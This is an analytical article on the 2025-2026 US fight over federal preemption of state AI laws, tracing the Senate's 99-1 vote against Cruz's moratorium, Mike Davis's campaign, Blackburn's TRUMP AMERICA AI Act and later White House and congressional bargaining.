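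Cruz, however, told the Senate that he had spoken to Trump the night before and that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement". That claim rests on Cruz's word, just as the texts rest on Davis's, and both men may be telling the truth. Trump could have liked the deal privately and still seen no reason to fight for it. He wanted to sign the budget bill by 4 July, and Greene was still threatening to oppose it in the House. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Senate Scraps Controversial AI Moratorium In Overnight Voting Session* called the provision a major sticking point for some conservative Republicans. Trump therefore had a good reason to stay out of the dispute even if Davis had never contacted him.

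### The vote, and why 99-1 overstates the opposition

The Senate voted shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, during a record-long series of votes on amendments to the budget bill. Before the vote, Blackburn told her colleagues that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy or AI imitations of artists. "But you know who has passed it?" she said. "It is our states." Ninety-nine senators, including Cruz, voted for her amendment. The budget bill became law on 4 July without the moratorium.

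Cruz said that the deal could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. He blamed "outside interests" and said that those who hated the moratorium included China, California Governor Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "transgender groups". Brown and O'Brien (2025) observed in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that he left out the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had opposed it. It is also doubtful that the deal would have passed easily. Even without Blackburn, the Democrats, Hawley, Paul, Collins and Murkowski would have made 51 votes against it, though Collins and Murkowski might not have opposed it if she had stood by the deal.

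Nguyen reads too much into the 52 Republican votes to strike the provision by treating them as "a blatant demonstration of MAGA political capital". Only about eight Republican senators had publicly opposed the moratorium or raised concerns about it before the vote. The rest had to decide at four in the morning whether to go on record for a provision that was going to lose and that Trump had declined to endorse. Cruz acknowledged that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", according to a report in The Hill quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. Once he had given up, his allies had nothing to gain by voting to keep the provision.

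Cruz had also withdrawn the compromise by then, so senators voted on the ten-year text, and any who would have accepted five years with exemptions had no way to show it. Even the one vote against the amendment is hard to interpret, because Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who cast it, opposed the whole budget bill and had just announced that he would not run again.

Blackburn's conduct is the best evidence that opposition to preemption was weaker than the 99-1 vote suggests. On Sunday she was willing to suspend most state AI laws for five years, as long as she believed that children and artists would keep their protections. Transformer concluded that a moratorium limited to state laws on extreme AI risks would probably have passed.

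### How much of this was Davis's doing

Republican staff and conservative tech lobbyists told The Verge that the result was entirely due to Davis and Bannon's influence. Jason Van Beek, chief government affairs officer at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on reducing AI risks, said "it basically went down the way Mike Davis and Steve Bannon describe". He was referring to their account on Bannon's show, "War Room", and sent Nguyen a link to the latest episode. These people had been counting votes or lobbying on the issue, so their view deserves some weight. But the staff and lobbyists were anonymous, and Van Beek was endorsing Davis and Bannon's own version of events.

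After The Verge published its story, Blackburn's spokesperson Audrey Cook disputed the central part of that version, that Bannon had persuaded the senator to drop the deal. Blackburn has an obvious interest in denying that a podcaster changed her mind, and Bannon has an interest in claiming credit. Blackburn said on Tuesday that there were "problems with the language", which fits the sequence of events. LawAI had published its analysis about ten hours before Davis phoned Bannon, and advocacy groups took it to the Senate leadership on Monday. Axios separately reported that her main motives were her support for Tennessee's AI laws and her long campaign for children's online safety.

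In her withdrawal statement, she warned that the provision could let Big Tech "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". The mention of conservatives suggests the populists had some influence. Kids and creators had been her concern all along, and the LawAI analysis dealt with laws that protect them. Davis's subject was political censorship, and the compromise had no exemption for laws against it. This is slight evidence, though, because Republicans had been complaining about censorship by technology companies for years.

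The campaign was also much older and larger than the "War Room" broadcasts. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) credits a coalition of governors, attorneys general, unions, religious organizations, more than 100 consumer and children's groups, and conservative pundits. More than 260 state lawmakers had written to Congress, according to MeriTalk. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Cruz's home state of Texas, asked him to remove the provision. She said in Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that it would have undone an AI-related child-protection law that Texas had just passed. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who is suing a chatbot company over her son's suicide, wrote that the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". By the time Davis called Bannon on Monday, these people had made the provision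 so unpopular that Cruz had to bargain for it.

Davis's influence on Blackburn probably mattered most after she learned the text was faulty. She could have asked Cruz to delete the burden condition, which would have saved the moratorium and given her the exemptions she wanted. Removing the provision altogether was harder for her. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that walking away from Cruz had "frozen whatever momentum was left" for the Kids Online Safety Act, the bill she had hoped to help by making the deal. Bannon and Davis were telling her that day, both in private and in front of an audience she needed, that she did not have to settle for better wording. They may have helped persuade her to remove the provision, but the only direct evidence is Bannon's account of what he told her.

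## From blocking preemption to setting terms for it, July 2025 to December 2026

After the 99-1 vote, supporters of the moratorium looked for another bill to attach it to, one that Congress could not easily refuse to pass. In November 2025 Trump publicly backed a ban on state AI laws, and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republicans might add one to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. Davis fought this attempt too, but by the end of the year he was endorsing a bill that would override some state laws.

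### The defense bill

The NDAA's supporters needed votes from both parties, which made Davis's task easier. Nguyen explained in *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks* that Democrats and Republicans on the Armed Services Committees had to agree on any wording. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii promised that Democrats would block the whole bill if it overrode state AI laws, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*. During the negotiations, a draft executive order leaked from the White House. It would have had several departments work with Sacks to punish states for "onerous" AI laws, and it stunned even some advocates of preemption.

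On 2 December, two days before the defense bill (NDAA) was expected to be released, the public still had not seen the preemption wording, Adams (2025) reported in *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA*. Republican leaders then gave up on adding it to the bill. Scalise admitted that the NDAA "wasn't the best place for this to fit" but said they were still looking at other places, McCarthy reported.

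In a Fox News article on 4 December, Davis attacked Cruz and "AI amnesty", his name for preemption without federal rules. He later said on "War Room" that his group and Bannon's show had helped stop both attempts. That is plausible, but Schatz's threat would probably have kept the provision out of the defense bill even without their help.

### The executive order of 11 December 2025

A president cannot cancel state laws by decree, so the executive order that Trump signed on 11 December (EO 14365) relied on lawsuits and funding conditions. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025). The commerce secretary had to identify state laws that conflicted with the order and, within 90 days, set conditions for states seeking the remaining BEAD broadband money. Cruz had tried to use the same fund as leverage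 in June.

MAGA populists pitched two alternative drafts to the White House that week, without success. Bannon told Axios that Sacks "completely misleads the President on preemption". The order made one concession to its critics by calling for a federal law that would not only forbid conflicting state laws but also protect children, copyright and communities and prevent censorship. The law firm Goodwin (2025) noted that the proposed law would spare state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure and the states' own use of AI.

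Those exceptions applied only to the legislation the White House would propose, and the administration did not treat them as a general promise. In February 2026, it wrote to the Utah Senate's Republican leader to oppose a bill that would have made AI developers publish public safety and child protection plans, Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*.

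Eight days after Trump signed the order, Davis praised it for setting a national policy to "end the 50-state patchwork" and "preempt unlawful state overreach". His statement appeared in *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a release from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. His praise is hard to reconcile with his campaign against amnesty, because the order threatened state laws before any federal rules existed to replace them. He praised it partly because he was endorsing Blackburn's plan to write the order into law with added protections, and he needed Trump's support for that. Bannon endorsed the plan in the same release, but his statement praised Blackburn for defeating the "AI amnesty push" and did not mention the order.

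### The four Cs

By then Davis was insisting that any federal law overriding state AI laws protect "the four Cs": children, conservatives, creators and communities. Otherwise, he said on "War Room", "there is no path to federal preemption" and "We'll stop it again." He also said that technology companies now accepted the list as the basis for negotiation and that he was in talks with Trump's AI team, including Sacks, South Shore Press reported.

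Lennett credits Davis with coining the phrase "4 Cs", but Blackburn wrote of "what I call the 4 Cs" in an April 2026 op-ed. Sacks's version covered child safety, communities, creators and censorship, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026), a think tank's defense of the administration's plan. Replacing "conservatives" with "censorship" changed the demand. Davis wanted to stop companies from silencing conservatives, but a law against censorship could instead stop the government from pressuring companies. The White House later proposed such a restriction on the government.

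The list also differs from the case Davis made in June 2025. Communities, which came to mean mostly electricity bills near data centers and jobs lost to AI, played almost no part in that case. His main complaint then was monopoly, which is not one of the four Cs, so a federal law could satisfy the whole list without reducing Google's dominance.

### Blackburn's bill and the White House framework

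Blackburn released the text of her plan on 18 March 2026 as a 291-page discussion draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. She had worked on it with the White House, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026). Two days later the White House published its own recommendations to Congress, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026), compared the two documents, and they differ on all four groups:

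| Group | Blackburn's draft | White House framework |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Chatbot developers must take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm; the Kids Online Safety Act becomes law; minors may not use AI companions | Parental controls, age checks and features that reduce the risk of exploitation and self-harm |
| Conservatives | Outside auditors check high-risk AI systems for political bias every year; federal agencies buy only ideologically neutral models | The federal government may not pressure companies over content, and citizens can seek redress if it does |
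| Creators | Training on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use; owners can subpoena training records; people control digital copies of their voice and likeness | Courts decide what is fair use; Congress considers collective licensing and protection against digital copies |
| Communities | Data center operators that refuse to protect local consumers from higher rates lose federal incentives; companies report AI-related layoffs every quarter | Congress writes the industry's pledge on electricity costs into law and speeds up permits |

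Davis had long wanted to end Section 230, and the March draft would also do that, according to the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. Her December outline had only narrowed Section 230, as the National Law Review's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026) describes.

Davis fully backed Blackburn's draft. In the Article III Project's *A3P Statement on the Introduction of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, he said it "delivers exactly what President Trump directed" and gave Sacks part of the credit. The quoted claim was wrong on copyright, at least. The White House wrote in its framework that training AI on copyrighted material does not break the law, and it asked Congress to leave the question to the courts. Blackburn's draft would have Congress decide that it does break the law.

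Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the framework gave the four groups too little. Carson (2026), in *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities*, noted that the framework included no duty of care toward children and warned Congress against "open-ended liability". It would also let states keep only general child protection laws. A state could still punish someone for sharing sexual images of children, but in Carson's reading it could not make a developer check its training data for such images before releasing a model. He compared this to letting families sue after a plane crash while banning tests of the planes.

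The Foundation for American Innovation replies that age checks are among the hardest rules to run state by state, so a national system could protect children better. That argument is reasonable for age checks, but it does not answer Carson's point about testing. The think tank itself regretted that the framework had no transparency or safety testing requirements for leading AI companies.

Thierer, who had proposed the original "learning period", had the opposite complaint about Blackburn's draft, that it would regulate first. *Blackburn’s Discussion Draft Is Not a Serious Starting Point* (Omaar, 2026) called it "a mood board for a set of long-standing grievances with Big Tech". That is a fair description of much of the draft, and its focus on those grievances is probably part of why Davis liked it.

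The Foundation for American Innovation criticized the draft in more detail in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026). Under current law, a work infringes copyright if it is substantially similar to someone else's. The draft would make an AI model's output infringing if it merely "derives from" copyrighted works, a term it does not define. Since everything a language model writes derives in some sense from its training data, the think tank concluded that the rule would make virtually every major model illegal.

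Requiring developers to license everything they train on would also create a problem that ought to bother Davis in particular, because Google and Meta can afford to pay and a small competitor may not be able to. Blackburn's December outline tried to address this by requiring nondiscriminatory access to licensed content, but a start-up would still have to pay for it. The liability rules have a similar effect. The National Law Review noted that small developers may lack the resources to defend themselves against federal officials, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs at once.

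### Which state laws the bill would displace

Blackburn's draft overrides little state law, even though eliminating "regulatory interstate chaos" is one of the aims in its full title. The National Law Review found that her December outline would preempt state laws on how the most advanced developers manage catastrophic risk, and "largely" preempt state laws on digital replicas of people. The March draft says that it does not preempt "any generally applicable law" that may address AI, though some of its titles have their own preemption rules. The Kids Online Safety Act, for example, overrides conflicting state laws but lets states protect minors more strictly.

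Federal rules would take over in both areas the outline named. Artists would get a national right in place of state laws like those Blackburn had defended in 2025. The Department of Energy would run a program to evaluate the most advanced models for dangers such as loss of control and use as weapons, and developers could not release a model until they had complied with it. If the department asked, they would have to hand over code and model weights, the files that make up a trained model. The Foundation for American Innovation called this dangerous because hackers have repeatedly broken into the department's networks.

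Davis did not talk about such dangers when he fought the moratorium or in his statement on the bill. But the bill put him in a coalition with groups that talk about them. Blackburn (2026), in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, listed him among her supporters alongside the Alliance for Secure AI and Carson's group, as well as the recording and film industries.

The draft would probably not affect the state laws that Davis criticized most. In his December endorsement he denounced state "algorithmic discrimination" mandates, which prohibit biased automated decisions and which he says force AI systems to give false answers. Brenda Leong, a lawyer at the firm ZwillGen, does not expect the bill to affect state laws on AI bias and automated decisions, according to IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*. The administration instead challenged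 those laws in court, where the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports.

### Did Davis retreat from states' rights?

In 2025 Davis objected mainly to preemption without federal rules, so accepting preemption in Blackburn's draft, which contains many such rules, is consistent with that objection. Even the Foundation for American Innovation, which wants preemption, described "no federal AI preemption without a corresponding national framework" as the consensus that came out of the moratorium fight.

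Many Republicans in the states hold a stricter view than Davis. In March 2026 more than 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that preemption takes away states' sovereignty and their ability to respond to new local harms, according to Lennett. A good federal law would not satisfy them, because Congress might take years to update it when a new harm appeared. Davis's terms do not meet this objection unless the federal law lets states go further, as the Kids Online Safety Act would.

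Davis's view of the states also became more selective. In June 2025 he defended Florida's and Texas's right to regulate platforms. By December he was using the industry's word, "patchwork", and attacking "blue-state speech policing". He seems to trust states to regulate AI when conservatives run them, which is more a political preference than a principle about federalism. That would explain why he praised an executive order that directed federal lawyers to challenge state laws before Congress had written any protections.

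### Bargaining over preemption in 2026

Two rival offers in June 2026 showed how far other politicians had accepted Davis's condition. House members Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first, a 269-page draft, on 4 June. It would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but leave states free to regulate how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and violations could cost them up to $1 million a day.

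The House draft included federal rules, mainly on model safety and the workforce, but they were mostly not the ones Davis had asked for. Trahan's office said the draft would preempt California's law on disclosing training data, one of the state protections for creators. State laws on children's use of chatbots were more likely to survive because they regulate use rather than development. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", a test similar to Davis's, and he thought the draft failed it.

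The White House made the second offer to senators about a week later. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety laws* (Stan, 2026) reports that states would lose the power to regulate AI for three years, and Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas and a federal age verification rule. Blackburn led the work on the text. The three measures would have addressed children's safety and some of the creators' demands, but they would not have settled the dispute over training data or required audits for political bias. Free speech groups objected to the package.

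On 20 July Trump met Cruz and Blackburn in the Oval Office. He did not endorse her package, according to *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026). Politico reported that Cruz doubted it could pass the Senate, but Punchbowl News later reported that he would back it. If so, Cruz, who had tried to suspend state laws with no federal rules in return, was now prepared to accept such rules in exchange for preemption. Davis's campaign had helped to make federal rules a condition of preemption, but Blackburn had been pushing the Kids Online Safety Act for years before that campaign. The Senate passed the act by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, as part of a larger package.

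The House was the main obstacle. In June it had advanced its own version of the children's bill, without the duty of care that senators of both parties regard as essential. By 21 July the two chambers had only 33 shared working days left in the year.

### The OpenAI copyright case and where preemption stands

Davis was willing to oppose the administration publicly when it sided with AI companies over creators. On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department filed a statement supporting OpenAI in the copyright litigation that includes The New York Times's lawsuit against the company. According to the copyright scholar Sag, the department argued that training language models on copyrighted works is "highly transformative" and should generally count as fair use. It wanted the court to consider training separately from any infringing output. Gizmodo's *Trump Admin Teams Up With OpenAI* reported that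 the department also argued that AI is critical to national security and that making development harder could help foreign rivals.

The filing broke with years of Justice Department support for copyright owners, according to NOTUS's *‘Darn Unusual’ DOJ Filing Has the Trump Administration on Different Path*. Davis called on the department to withdraw it. The filing does not bind Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the case, but it made the administration's position plainer than the March framework, in which the White House had acknowledged opposing arguments. Davis could hardly have kept quiet after saying for more than a year that AI companies steal from creators, but protesting carried some risk because his influence depends on access to Trump.

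Senators were still working on a compromise that month. A draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft appears to combine preemption with federal rules, but the power to block models goes well beyond anything Davis had demanded in 2025.

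Congress had still not passed a preemption law by early December. The privacy group EPIC, which has contested every federal move toward preemption since December 2025, maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Some lawyers who want stricter regulation still want it to come from Washington. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress, not the states, should control a technology so central to national security and foreign relations. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, argues that the Democrats' gains in the November midterms will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. Until one passes, companies have to obey state AI laws unless a court blocks them.
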